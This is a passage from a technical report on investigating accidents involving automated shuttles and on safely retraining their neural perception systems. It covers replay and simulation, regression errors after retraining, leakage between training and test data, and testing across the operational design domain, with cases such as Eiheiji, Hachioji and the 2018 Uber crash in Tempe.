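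Replay also shows the network's scores for the bicycle. In their own evaluation, the Eiheiji developers counted a detection as correct only if its score was at least 70%. Suppose the vehicle used the same threshold. If the bicycle scored 60% in image after image, a lower threshold would have kept the detection, but if the network never proposed a bicycle, no threshold would have helped.

Replay has two limits. If the recorder saved only lists of detected objects, engineers can replay the fusion and the braking rules but not the network. The recording also follows the path the cart actually took. If a modified system brakes ten metres before the bicycle, the next recorded image still comes from a cart that kept going. Engineers therefore need a simulation to find out whether the modified cart would have stopped in time.

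A simulation has to generate new sensor data, and a network may react differently to artificial images than to real ones. *SIP第２期自動運転最終成果報告書*, a report from the Japanese research programme SIP-adus, describes how researchers took scenes in which cameras or lidars had failed to recognise something during road trials and rebuilt them in a virtual environment. They checked whether the failures recurred and used the differences to improve their sensor models. An accident investigation needs the same check, because if the simulated bicycle is easier to recognise than the real one, the simulation will make the detector seem less likely to have been the cause.

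### Changing one thing at a time

Once the replay matches the log, engineers can change one element and keep the rest fixed. For the Eiheiji accident, they could replace the network's output with a hand-drawn box around the bicycle and see whether the simulated cart stops. They could also keep the missed detection and allow the emergency brake to act on unknown objects.

If either change alone prevents the collision, the accident required both the miss and the braking rule. Calling one of them *the* cause would be misleading, and the developer can repair either or both. Testing only one change at a time can also miss causes. Suppose the network missed the bicycle and the path check would have ignored the protruding pedal anyway. Correcting only the network would not stop the cart, and neither would correcting only the path check if it works properly only on classified objects. An investigator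 who tried each change separately would wrongly clear both, so testing likely pairs is also worthwhile.

Running the same scene with a different vehicle's settings is also useful. After an automated bus damaged property in Tokoname in January 2024, its operator, Aisan Technology, blamed the way the system was set up for the route. It announced that the problem was specific to that vehicle and could not occur in its other projects. Such a claim determines whether one vehicle or a whole fleet stays in the depot.

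Engineers can also recreate the accident physically, with the same vehicle and a bicycle in the same place. This tests the real sensors, brakes and timing together, but it can't reproduce the exact light, dirt and movement of the day. In May 2026, an automated bus in Komatsu, Japan, scraped a kerb outside the station. Two months later, the city reported that the logs showed the front wheels had not followed the steering angle requested by the driving system. Investigators inspected the steering parts and tried to recreate the event, first at the depot and then at the station, but could not reproduce it.

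The investigators found nothing wrong with the automated driving system or with the parts used in manual steering, so they concluded that the fault was in the steering equipment used only in automated mode. The operator replaced all of this equipment and added a function that stops the bus if the requested and actual steering angles differ too much. The logs are good evidence that the steering was at fault, not perception. The evidence for which steering part failed is weaker because it rests on elimination, but the new monitoring function would help even if the investigators had picked the wrong part.

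If an error occurs only occasionally, a re-enactment that doesn't reproduce it is weak evidence that the learned component wasn't the cause. Suppose a detector misses a certain bicycle on one approach in 20, and each approach is independent. The chance of ten approaches without a miss is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. It would take 59 approaches to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one miss.

Few investigations can be certain about everything, so it helps to say how certain each finding is. In its report on the Paralympic village accident, 自動運転車事故調査委員会 used four fixed expressions to mark findings as certain, almost certain, likely, or possible but not likely. On that scale, the public evidence on Eiheiji makes it almost certain that the camera missed the bicycle, but likely at best that a correct detection would have prevented the collision.

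The committee could in principle investigate such a case itself, because its remit covers accidents at Level 3 and above. But in January 2024 its chair, Yoshihiro Suda, listed only one automated-vehicle investigation he had worked on, that of the Paralympic accident.

### Would a correct detection have prevented the collision?

At 4 km/h, with half a second of delay and braking at 2 m/s², the Eiheiji cart needs less than a metre to stop. Even a very late detection would have left enough room to stop, provided the software placed the pedal in the cart's path and braked for it.

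No shuttle accident seems to have a public record detailed enough to follow this question through to the end, but a fatal accident with a test car does. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road. The NTSB reconstructed the system's outputs in its 2019 report on the collision:

| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
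| --- | --- | --- |
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None, outside the car's path |
| 5.2 s | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Alternating between vehicle and other | Alternating between stationary and moving along the next lane |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's path |

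The sensors detected Herzberg when the car was more than 100 metres away. But each time her classification changed, the software stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she would go, so it treated her as stationary. The system also could not predict that a pedestrian would cross the road outside a crosswalk.

When the software finally placed her in the car's path, 1.2 seconds before impact, it delayed braking for one second. Uber had added this delay to prevent hard braking after false alarms. The car began to slow down only 0.2 seconds before impact and hit her at about 63 km/h.

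At 2.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 50 metres away. With half a second of delay and braking at 7 m/s², it could have stopped within about 38 metres, so the software could still have prevented the collision if it had predicted that she would keep crossing. The unstable classification mattered because a hand-written rule discarded her tracking history every time her class changed. If the software had kept that history, a stable but wrong class might have led to a better prediction than a series of classes that were sometimes nearly right.

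The investigators found that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. They also criticised Uber for failing to adequately assess safety risks and supervise its drivers. Explaining the death therefore requires looking beyond the detector's errors.

Uber later replayed the recorded sensor data through revised software. According to the company, the new version recognised a pedestrian at 88 metres and began braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. This is good evidence that the new software would have handled that scene. But Uber had changed several parts of the system, so the replay can't separate the effect of better classification from the effects of keeping the tracking history or removing the braking delay.

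### Faults and insufficiencies

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers dangerous behaviour that occurs without a fault such as a broken wire or a software bug. The standard attributes this behaviour to a functional insufficiency, which means that the specification was incomplete or the component's performance was too limited for the situation. A triggering condition, such as the tour bus that passed closely in Gothenburg, exposes the insufficiency.

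At Eiheiji, the camera network's inability to recognise the parked bicycle was probably an insufficiency of performance, and the bicycle was the triggering condition. If the emergency brake had no rule for unknown objects, that was an insufficiency of specification. A corrupted parameter file would be a fault, though it could produce the same miss. Comparing the file's hash with that of the approved version takes a few minutes and shows whether the file was corrupted.

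A bus accident in Hachioji, in western Tokyo, shows how easily a conventional fault can be mistaken for a perception failure. On 29 August 2025, the bus was driving itself at about 20 km/h, with a driver on board, when it suddenly swerved left and hit a roadside tree at about 10 km/h. Three people suffered minor injuries. A bystander might reasonably have concluded that the bus failed to detect the tree.

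The Tokyo Metropolitan Government traced the swerve to old position data. The control software normally read a new target position every tenth of a second. At one point it failed to do so and used a position from 22 seconds earlier that was still in memory, so the bus tried to steer back towards it. The flaw had existed since the software was developed, and investigators reproduced it from the logs and in simulation.

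Two other weaknesses made the flaw dangerous. A limit on sudden steering, meant to prevent skidding and rollover, did not apply at such low speeds, so the system could turn the wheels about 25 degrees to the left. The software then planned a path without accounting for the angle of the wheels. There was no tree on the planned path, so the collision-avoidance function did not act, and the bus had no independent collision-avoidance system. A perfect tree detector would probably have made no difference, because the software was checking a path that the bus was not following.

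The stale data was a fault. The missing steering limit and independent function are better described as insufficiencies of specification. The planned remedies address all three by adding time stamps to the data, limits on steering, and a separate collision-avoidance system. The last two would also help against undiscovered faults.

In Hachioji, investigators could identify the flaw and explain step by step how it turned the wheels. They can rarely explain a missed bicycle as completely. Replay can show that certain parameters and images produce a low score, but not why. The developer is then tempted to look for the explanation in the training data.

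### When missing training data is a cause

"The training data lacked such cases" is always true if "such cases" means scenes exactly like the accident, because no training set contains the same bicycle in the same position and light. In that sense, the explanation adds nothing to the fact that the network failed on something new. It is also true of every other miss, including one caused by a poor camera or a threshold that was too high.

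The claim that the training data lacked a certain group of images explains the accident only if investigators define that group without referring to the failure. They might choose riderless bicycles parked beside the path and seen from the front. They can then count how many training images fit this description and test the old network on other images that fit it. If the network recognises most of these bicycles, the gap is a poor explanation for this accident. If it misses far more of them than of other bicycles, the explanation becomes plausible.

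A stronger test is to train two new versions of the network, one with extra images of parked bicycles and the other with the same number of ordinary images from the route. If only the first version improves on parked bicycles that neither has seen in training, the lack of such images probably mattered. Engineers should repeat the training several times, because randomness in training can also change the result. Testing only on the accident images would prove little, since a network can learn to recognise one particular bicycle against one fence.

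Even a successful experiment does not rule out other causes. Additional data may compensate for a low-resolution camera, for example, even if a lack of data was not the original problem. Wrong labels could also be the cause. If annotators had overlooked parked bicycles in the existing images, training would have taught the network to ignore them, no matter how many the images contained.

At Eiheiji, the training data did include bicycles. The network was trained on 62,094 labelled images, 9,626 from the route and the rest from a test site, and the examples the consortium published from the route include bicycles. The figures don't show how many of the bicycles were parked or how they were positioned.

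The test results are no more specific. In 1,898 images from the route, the network found 87.2% of 3,083 people, vehicles and bicycles, and missed about 395. If 90 of the 3,083 had been parked bicycles, it could have missed all of them and still scored 87.2%. The developers considered the performance adequate because the network worked as expected in the braking tests and in trials on the route. But neither the overall figure nor the listed tests with moving bicycles would have revealed a weakness with parked bicycles.

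A gap in the data can also point to a mistake in planning. The route at Eiheiji is reserved for pedestrians and cyclists, so the developers could easily have foreseen a parked bicycle. If they had no images of one, it would be worth finding out how they decided what to collect. Otherwise they may fill this gap and leave similar ones for pushchairs or wheelchairs.

### How often learned recognition is to blame

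The available counts are small. In fiscal 2025, Japan's transport ministry published a collection of accidents and other safety events from government-supported trials. It counted one event related to the automated driving functions in 2022, two in 2023 and five in 2024, and attributed the increase to the growing number of trials. The counts include only events known to the ministry, and the collection does not show whether Eiheiji is among them.

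The ministry describes six examples of automation-related events, rewritten from real cases, and none is clearly a failure of learned recognition. In one, a passenger fell when the vehicle accelerated suddenly. In another, the vehicle steered into a roadside structure because of a software error. Two drivers were wrong about whether the vehicle was in automated mode, and one vehicle hit a kerb after engineers had set up the route incorrectly.

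The remaining example resembles one of the possible explanations for Eiheiji. The system detected an oncoming vehicle but checked for collisions only within a set zone. Because of the shape of the road, part of the automated vehicle had moved outside this zone, and the two vehicles' mirrors touched. The driver had assumed there was no danger because the system did not react. Better recognition would not have helped, since the system had already detected the other vehicle.

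Japan's traffic accident research institute includes insufficient training of image-recognition AI in an accompanying list of contributing factors. It advises against relying on AI alone where a vehicle must reliably detect many kinds of events. The list doesn't show how often this factor contributed, so although the public examples point mostly to other causes, learned recognition can't be ruled out as a cause of accidents.

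The counts also depend on how officials classify events. The ministry lists 14 events in 2024 as unrelated to automated driving functions. One example it gives of such an event is an automated vehicle that detected a pedestrian while turning, stopped in the junction and was hit from behind by a bus. The automated system may still have contributed to that collision by stopping unnecessarily or braking harder than it had to. The counts would be more useful if officials recorded, for each event, whether anyone replayed the sensor data and whether a correct detection would have prevented the collision.

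## What retraining changes and what it can break

An investigation may conclude that the detector missed a parked bicycle and that a correct detection would have stopped the shuttle. Retraining the detector is then the obvious repair, but the developer has at least six others to choose from, and each leaves something different to prove:

| Repair | What changes | What the developer still has to show |
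| --- | --- | --- |
| Add data and retrain from scratch | Potentially every parameter | The new detector finds parked bicycles in general, and still finds what the old one found |
| Fine-tune (continue training from the old parameters) | The same parameters, usually by less | The same, though there may be fewer new errors |
| Lower the detection threshold | Which scores count as detections | The extra false detections don't cause too much hard braking |
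| Change the fusion rule, for example to brake for unclassified objects | How the software combines its sensors | The shuttle doesn't stop for every leaf and bird |
| Restrict the ODD | When the shuttle may run | The failure occurs only in the excluded conditions, and someone or something notices those conditions in time |
| Alter the route | Where the shuttle runs | The new stretch is no more dangerous than the old one |
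| Add staff | Who can step in | People can react fast enough, every day |

Lowering the threshold is the easiest repair to reason about. The network stays the same, so the detector still reports everything it reported before, and the replay has already shown whether it would have reported the bicycle at a lower threshold.

Operating restrictions and extra staff reduce the danger from the detector's weakness but don't fix it. Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues (2023), in *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems*, note that an operating restriction can sometimes make a new model unnecessary. A restriction would suit a failure that occurs only at dusk better than one involving parked bicycles, which can appear at any hour. Extra staff help only if they have the right instructions, which the guard in the Paralympic village did not have.

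### Why retraining is not a local patch

In hand-written software, an engineer can add a rule for parked bicycles without changing the rule for pedestrians. A neural network has no separate part for parked bicycles, because it uses many of the same parameters and calculated features, such as edges and outlines, to recognise all kinds of objects.

A toy network with two features shows what can go wrong. Suppose it measures how upright (x₁) and how rounded (x₂) an object looks, and calculates the score

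s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂

with the parameters w₁ = 0.25 and w₂ = 0.40 and a threshold of 0.35. A pedestrian in a long coat has the features (0.8, 0.5) and therefore a score of 0.40, so the network detects them. The developer now adds images of bicycles leaning against a fence. The fence posts have the features (1, 0). They aren't objects that the network should report, so training pushes their score down. If one training step lowers w₁ by 0.1, the pedestrian's score falls to 0.32 and the network misses them, although the new images contain no pedestrians at all.

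The objects most at risk are those that share features with the added images. A real network has millions of parameters and learns its own features, so nobody can list these objects in advance. Picardi and colleagues say that even small changes in the data may have unpredictable effects on the model. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception*, add that extra data for a rare case may affect performance on other cases, and that tests may not reveal this effect.

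Keeping the old pedestrian images in the training set helps because they push the pedestrian's score back up. Without them, the network may lose abilities it learned earlier, which researchers call forgetting. *KROMA* (Tian, Nayan and colleagues, 2026) reports this in detectors that combine cameras, lidar and radar, and that were updated continuously during operation as the weather, road type and light changed. Even with correct labels, performance fluctuated and declined, particularly in conditions the detectors had seen earlier. When the detectors learned from their own guesses instead, the updates could make them worse outright. A shuttle developer who retrains in the office has more control, but could still end up with a detector that works better in winter but worse in summer.

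Training also involves chance, since the network usually starts from random parameters and processes the images in random order. *Towards Reliable Detection of Empty Space* (2025) reports five training runs of the same detector on street scenes. The detector's mean average precision, which combines missed and false detections in one figure, was 51.46 with a spread of 0.82, so overall performance was fairly stable. Results on single scenes can vary more, so *Perception Modules Meet End-to-End Driving* (2026) averages each scene's driving score over five runs.

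This matters when a developer trains several versions and keeps one that passes the accident scene. If each version has a 40% chance of passing, the chance that at least one of five passes is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The chosen version does handle that recording, but retraining fails 60% of the time. Reporting how many of the five versions passed would be more informative.

### Fewer misses, but new failures

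A regression error is a case that the old model handled correctly and the new model gets wrong. Suppose a developer runs both models on the same 10,000 pedestrians. The old model misses 100 of them. The new model detects 70 of those 100, but misses 50 others:

| | New model detects | New model misses | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Old model detects | 9,850 | 50 | 9,900 |
| Old model misses | 70 | 30 | 100 |
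| Total | 9,920 | 80 | 10,000 |

Total misses fall from 100 to 80, and recall rises from 99.0% to 99.2%, but 50 of those 80 misses are new, in cases the old model got right. Recall alone isn't enough to detect this, because it would be the same if the new model had fixed 20 cases and broken none, or fixed all 100 and broken 80.

Researchers call the 50 new failures negative flips, and their share of all cases, here 0.5%, the negative flip rate. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) defines forgetting, a separate measure, as the number of new failures minus the number of corrections. That definition also works for shuttle perception. In the example, forgetting is 50 − 70 = −20, so the model has improved overall but still has 50 negative flips.

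Although the new model has 20 fewer misses in total, it may not be safer, because misses are rarely equally dangerous. If they were, the total would be a good measure, since a pedestrian whom only the old model missed deserves as much protection as one whom only the new model misses. *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection* (2025) argues that tests should concentrate on pedestrians close to the vehicle. Suppose 5 of the 70 corrected misses involved a pedestrian in the shuttle's path at roughly its stopping distance, but 20 of the 50 new ones did, so that the most dangerous misses increased by 15.

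The operator may also have adapted to the old model's weaknesses, for example by posting a guide at a difficult crossing or telling attendants where to be careful. Nobody has done this for the retrained model's new weaknesses. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar risk in medicine, where doctors who are used to an old diagnostic model may fail to catch the unfamiliar mistakes of its replacement.

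The improvement could also be due to chance. If the two models were equally good and results for different pedestrians were independent, a split at least as uneven as 70 to 50 would still occur about 8% of the time.

### How large regressions have been in experiments

Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced the negative flip rate in *Positive-Congruent Training*. They compared two image-recognition networks that differed only in their random starting parameters. Both classified 78.3% of the test images correctly, but they differed on 10.4% of the images. Replacing one network with the other would therefore introduce new errors on about 5% of images, with no gain in accuracy.

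Yan and colleagues also doubled the training data, which is closer to what a developer does after an accident. The error rate fell from 28.58% to 23.65%, but the new network got 3.98% of the images wrong that the old one had got right. It must therefore have corrected about 8.9% of the images, with nearly one new error for every two corrections. Fine-tuning from the old network's parameters did not prevent new errors either.

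These networks sorted photographs into 1,000 classes and were wrong about a quarter of the time, so a pedestrian detector shouldn't be expected to have the same rates. But later studies have found the same pattern. A study by You and colleagues compared 16 methods for repairing networks on five image-classification tasks. One aggressive method corrected 36.49% of the old model's mistakes and introduced new mistakes on 12.39% of images. The first percentage counts only images that the old model got wrong. For a network with an error rate of about 34%, like one in the study, the method would correct mistakes on 12.6% of all images and introduce them on 12.4%. One very cautious method introduced almost no mistakes, but on four of the five tasks it also corrected none. Fine-tuning methods generally introduced fewer mistakes than methods that retrained the network more drastically, but they also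 corrected fewer.

Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues (2025), in *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model*, worked with 10,186 images of cars that Fujitsu had collected for security applications. They searched for better values for a small number of the network's parameters instead of retraining it. For partly hidden cars, they could keep overall accuracy from falling, but the network still got some images wrong that it had previously gotten right. When they tried to rule out every regression in both the training and the test data, the number of repairs dropped to about zero or one.

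A strict requirement of "no regressions" could therefore stop a developer from fixing the failure that caused the accident. Nakagawa and colleagues also point out that a repair method can only protect cases the developer already has, so even a perfect result on those cases does not guarantee correct performance on new ones.

*Focus, Align, and Sustain* (2026) found that object detectors were more prone to forget previously learned object categories when they learned new ones. Its method reduced this forgetting but still had difficulty with small and partly hidden objects. That weakness is worrying for a shuttle, which has to detect a child stepping out between parked cars.

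### When the rest of the software depends on the old model

A better detector can make the shuttle drive worse if other software was tuned to the old detector's output. Suppose the old detector consistently places pedestrians half a metre too far away, and engineers have increased the braking margin to compensate. A new detector that measures distances correctly will make the shuttle stop half a metre too early, which could be enough to block a crossing. Similarly, if the new network recognises pedestrians just as well but generally gives them lower scores, the old threshold may discard many correct detections.

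Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) demonstrated this kind of problem on real street images in *Fixes That Fail*. Their system estimated distances from a pair of cameras and passed them to separate detectors for cars and pedestrians. They replaced the distance model with one that had a lower average error (1.21 instead of 1.28) and retrained the detectors to match. With one type of detector, average precision still fell from 34.42 to 27.64 for pedestrians and fell slightly for cars.

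The new distance model was better at close range but worse far away. Most cars were fairly far away, so car detection got worse. The researchers measured pedestrian detection only within 20 metres, where the distances had improved, but the pedestrian detector had also trained on people farther away, whose shapes were now noisier. The new distance model raised pedestrian precision from 30.53 to 34.20, but only after the researchers had identified this problem and removed the distant pedestrians from the training data.

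The effect can be much larger when a learned driving component receives the perception network's internal numbers instead of a list of objects. In *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) trained the same perception network again from a different random start and connected it to an unchanged driving component. In a simulated right turn into dense traffic, the driving score fell from 98.58 to 34.91. This score combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and other violations. The second network was almost as good at perception as the first but represented the same scene with different internal numbers.

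Shuttles like WATonoBus should be less vulnerable because their hand-written planners can use bounding boxes from any detector. The experiment also covered only one kind of traffic situation. Still, it strongly suggests that developers of newer shuttles with learned planners can't approve a perception update by testing perception alone.

### What reduces regressions, and at what cost

The simplest precaution is to train on old and new data together. This takes storage and computing time, and the developer must have kept the old data.

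A developer can also penalise the new network for departing from the old one's outputs. Yan and colleagues did this with a method called focal distillation, which adds the following penalty for each training image:

penalty = (α + β × c) × distance between the old and new outputs

Here c is 1 if the old network classified the image correctly and 0 otherwise. With the best settings, α = 1 and β = 5, departing from a correct answer was penalized six times as heavily as departing from a wrong one. When they only retrained the same network, the penalty reduced the negative flip rate from 6.44% to 2.35% and barely changed the error rate.

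The penalty reduced overall accuracy more when the data was doubled. It cut new errors from 3.98% to 2.85% of images, but raised the new network's error rate from 23.65% to 24.77%. These figures imply that corrections fell from about 8.9% to 6.5% of images, so the method lost roughly two corrections for every new error it prevented. That may be a poor trade-off after an accident, when the developer particularly needs the corrections.

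An ensemble, which averages the outputs of several networks, reduces regressions without this loss of accuracy. Yan and colleagues measured a negative flip rate of 1.70% with 16 networks in each ensemble, and the error rate also fell. But running 16 networks takes about 16 times the computing power of running one, and a shuttle has to process camera images several times a second.

Running just the old and new models together is more realistic. You et al. tested several ways of combining the original and repaired models' outputs, including averaging their scores, and found fewer regressions while accuracy stayed fairly high. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) mentions related methods that choose between the two outputs case by case. For a shuttle, the most cautious rule is to keep every pedestrian that either model detects. In the example with 10,000 pedestrians,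 the shuttle would miss only the 30 that both models miss, compared with 80 for the new model alone. It would also keep both models' false detections, so it might brake hard more often.

Developers can also limit which parameters change. Tian and colleagues freeze the shared parameters and store a separate set of adjustments for each combination of weather, road type and light. They also repeat earlier examples during training. Their detector scored 7.7 percentage points higher than the best alternative, but it processes only 2.65 frames a second and needs labelled data while it adapts. The developer would also have to test each set of adjustments and the switching between them. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) found that one popular way of freezing most of a network and training only a small set of added parameters was insufficient for driving models that combine images and language.

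Using a separate network for each region can at least limit how far a regression spreads. Madala and Do, in *The Need for Location-based Machine Learning Models for Level 5 Automated Vehicles*, discuss a fleet that crashes in the snow in one region. If all regions share a network, the company has to check the repaired version in every region, including those without snow. With regional networks, it has to check only the region where the crashes happened. This suits shuttles well because they drive short, known routes. But a manufacturer with shuttles in 20 towns would have 20 networks to maintain, and a fix to one would not automatically apply to the others.

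### Keeping the accident out of the test data

A test shows how the network handles new cases only if the network has not trained on the test cases or near copies of them. Suppose a shuttle approaches a parked bicycle at 12 km/h and its camera takes 64 images. The developer randomly assigns each image to the training data (80%) or the held-out test set (20%). The shuttle moves 33 cm between images, and about 96% of the test images will come directly before or after a training image, so the network could do well on this test by memorising one bicycle.

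If the accident scene is in the training data, a test on that scene is informative only when the new model fails it, which shows that the repair has not worked. A pass could mean that the model has become better at recognising parked bicycles, or only that it has memorised the one in that scene. Abrecht and colleagues call this overlap between training and test data "leakage", and warn that recordings from the same neighbourhood can cause it too.

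A sound split between training and test data keeps everything from one event in the same set. If one image of an encounter is in the training data, the lidar recordings, any darkened or mirrored copies, the simulated reconstruction and any re-enactment with the same bicycle belong there too. The test set should contain other encounters, with other bicycles.

The time between training and test recordings also matters, because recordings made a few minutes apart often show the same parked cars, light and people. It is better to test on days after the last training recording, since the shuttle will also carry passengers after that date. If the service runs in several seasons, the test set should cover them.

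Splitting the data by place is less straightforward for a shuttle. Testing on streets absent from the training data shows whether the network recognises bicycles or has only memorised a certain fence. But the shuttle will pass that fence every day, so having trained on the route is an advantage that the test should take into account. A developer could reasonably use two test sets, one from new days on the same route to estimate performance in service and one from unfamiliar streets to detect memorisation.

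The developer also has to decide whether to train on the accident recording. If engineers leave it out and train on similar scenes with other bicycles in other places, the recording remains a fair test of the retrained network, at least the first time they use it. But it may be the best example they have, especially if they don't fully understand why the network failed. Training on it is defensible as long as nobody later presents a pass on that scene as evidence that the repair works in general.

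You et al. used separate datasets for the original training, the repair, choosing the best repaired version, and the final test, because some earlier studies had used test data for the repair or to choose the best version. The third set is easy to overlook. If a developer trains ten versions and picks the one with the best score, that score is probably partly luck, and the developer needs fresh data to measure how much.

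Information from a test set can leak into training even when none of its images are used for training. *DriveDreamer-RSI* (2026) describes a system that finds validation scenes where a detector performs badly, then edits similar scenes from the training set to produce more training data. The system rightly keeps the validation scenes out of training, but they still determine what extra data the detector is trained on, so its score on them will probably rise more than its performance elsewhere. An engineer who looks through the failures in a test set and then collects similar images creates the same problem.

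### A fixed regression suite

A regression suite is a fixed collection of recordings on which the developer runs every new version of the model. It should contain past accidents and near misses, ordinary crossings that the old model handled well, and harmless things such as leaves and geese for which the shuttle should not brake hard. The developer compares the old and new models on each recording and examines every new failure, even if the new model performs better overall.

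Counting regression errors by encounter rather than by image makes sense because the tracker can bridge isolated missed detections. If the new model first detects a pedestrian at 9 metres and the approval is based on detection at 15 metres, the encounter counts as a regression error, even if the model detects the pedestrian in every later image.

The test software needs version control too. *One Verdict Is Not Enough* (2026) describes a test of learned models that predict how scenes develop. When the researchers corrected a fault in the test software, accuracy rose only from 48.3% to 48.5%, but 11 test results changed. A shuttle developer could easily mistake changes like these for effects of retraining. Rerunning the old model with the corrected test software before comparing it with the retrained model prevents this mistake.

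A test suite becomes less informative the more often a developer uses it to choose between versions. Suppose it contains 30 recordings of parked bicycles, and every version misses one parked bicycle in ten. Each version has about a 4% chance (0.9³⁰) of passing all 30. If the developer trains 20 versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 58%. The developer can truthfully report that the chosen version passed every test, although it still misses one parked bicycle in ten.

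Abrecht and colleagues describe the usual defence, a test set that the developers never see, but they note that it too leaks information each time someone evaluates another model on it. A developer could therefore use one suite freely during development and leave a second with the independent assessor, who runs it only on versions the developer intends to install and keeps count of them. If a version fails and the assessor explains why, the developer needs the recordings it failed on to fix the problem, so they can no longer serve as a hidden test. The assessor then has to replace them, and a service with three or four shuttles may need months to record enough new encounters.

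## Testing across the operational design domain

"Safe for the ODD" could mean that the shuttle is safe on average over its expected trips, safe in every condition the ODD lists, including the rare ones, or safe even in conditions nobody thought to list. These claims need different tests, and a model can satisfy one but not another.

Suppose a shuttle meets 10,000 pedestrians a year, 100 of them in fog at dusk, and the approval requires it to detect at least 98% of them in time:

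| | Encounters | Missed | Detected |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fog at dusk | 100 | 60 | 40.0% |
| All other conditions | 9,900 | 50 | 99.5% |
| Total | 10,000 | 110 | 98.9% |

The model passes on average, but it misses most pedestrians in fog at dusk. More than half of its misses come from 1% of the encounters.

One reason to use the average is that it counts every miss equally, and the total number of people hit matters a great deal. But the average depends on a forecast of how people will use the route. If an unusually foggy autumn raised the share of encounters in fog at dusk from 1% to 4%, the same model would detect only 97.1% of pedestrians and fail. The risk also falls repeatedly on the same people, such as children who walk home from school at dusk.

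Requiring good results in every listed condition protects these children, but whether a model passes depends on how finely the developer divides the conditions. A model may pass in "fog" but fail in "fog at dusk". If the divisions are too fine, most conditions contain one encounter or none, which is too few to judge the model by. The developer and the assessor should therefore agree on the list before anyone sees the results.

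No list of tests can directly show that the shuttle is safe in conditions the list leaves out. Douchain and Arbaretier's example ODD for a shuttle in a bus lane lists cars, buses, scooters, motorcycles, bicycles, pedestrians and vans as the road users it may meet. It omits dogs and doesn't make clear whether someone in a wheelchair counts as a pedestrian. To address such gaps, ISO 21448 combines tests of known triggering conditions with a search for unknown ones. A search that finds nothing is weak evidence that none exist, so protection against surprises has to come largely from other parts of the shuttle, such as a rule to brake for unclassified objects.

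### Turning an ODD into tests

To test a system across its operational design domain, engineers break the domain down into attributes, such as distance or light, and give each a range of values. They combine these values into scenarios, decide what data they need for each scenario, and report results by condition. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes this whole process for SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a simulator. SMIRK is designed for a car, but no shuttle developer seems to have published anything as complete.

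SMIRK's operational design domain is deliberately small. The car drives at up to 70 km/h on a single-lane country road, in clear weather with the sun overhead. There is no other traffic and at most one pedestrian, who moves in a straight line at less than 15 km/h. When the radar detects an object less than four seconds from a collision, a neural network checks whether the camera image contains a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then rejects images that look unlike the training data, so that the car doesn't brake for objects such as traffic cones.

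Here is how some of the ODD's attributes became data and results:

| Attribute | Range in the ODD | Simulated data | Separate results |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distance | Up to 80 m for most requirements | Starting points every 10 m, from 10 to 100 m | Under 50 m; 50 m or more |
| Pedestrian's speed | Under 15 km/h | 1, 2, 3 and 4 m/s | Walking; running |
| Appearance | Adults, children, road workers | Eight human figures | Men; women; children |
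| Visibility | Whole or partial views | Figures entering and leaving the image | Partly visible |

Each figure appeared in 616 scenarios, for 4,928 in all, including crossings from both sides at seven angles and people walking along the road. Another 100 scenarios contained simple shapes such as cones and cubes, for which the car should not brake.

Borg and colleagues then divided the data by human figure. They trained the network on three figures and used three others for the final verification: a woman in business clothes, a child and a construction worker. Engineers from a company that had not developed the network led this verification. This split is stricter than keeping each encounter in one set, because the figures in the final test were new to the network.

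### Why nobody tests every combination

A shuttle's ODD is much larger. Six types of weather, four light levels, eight object types, five poses, five distances and four degrees of occlusion (how much of the object is hidden) give

6 × 4 × 8 × 5 × 5 × 4 = 19,200 combinations.

Some of these combinations are impossible, such as a parked bicycle in a crouching posture. But the list omits the road surface, dirt on the lens and the background, and each would multiply the total. Recording each combination once, at five minutes each, would take 1,600 hours.

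The developer could instead sample encounters at random from normal service. A random sample gives a fair estimate of average performance, but 1,000 encounters can cover at most 5% of the combinations, and only about ten would be in fog at dusk. Alternatively, the developer could collect a fixed number of encounters, say 50, for each of the 24 pairs of weather and light. This provides evidence about performance in rare weather but still leaves pose and occlusion to chance. To estimate average performance, the developer must then weight the results by how often each pair occurs.

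Pairwise testing chooses scenarios so that every pair of values from different attributes occurs together at least once. It assumes that many failures require only one or two unusual conditions. There are 48 pairs of weather and object type, so it needs at least 48 tests, far fewer than the 19,200 needed to cover every full combination. However, the tests might include fog at dusk, a parked bicycle in fog and a parked bicycle at dusk, but not a parked bicycle in fog at dusk. The six attributes have 2,918 possible combinations of three values, and 50 tests can cover at most 1,000 of them.

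Borg and colleagues used this approach to reduce 2,430 combinations of pedestrian, position, speed and direction to 25 driving scenarios. Six pedestrian appearances and five walking directions make 30 pairs, and each scenario can cover only one of them, so the 25 scenarios can't cover every pair of values, although they report that they do.

Only one scenario in the published list has a pedestrian coming straight towards the car, and it is one of the two that ended in a collision. SMIRK braked as soon as its rules allowed, but the pedestrian started only 20 metres away, and the car hit them at almost its full speed of 16 m/s (58 km/h). Both collisions still met the test criterion, which required only that SMIRK start braking. A shuttle developer who borrows this test design should also require the vehicle to stop in time.

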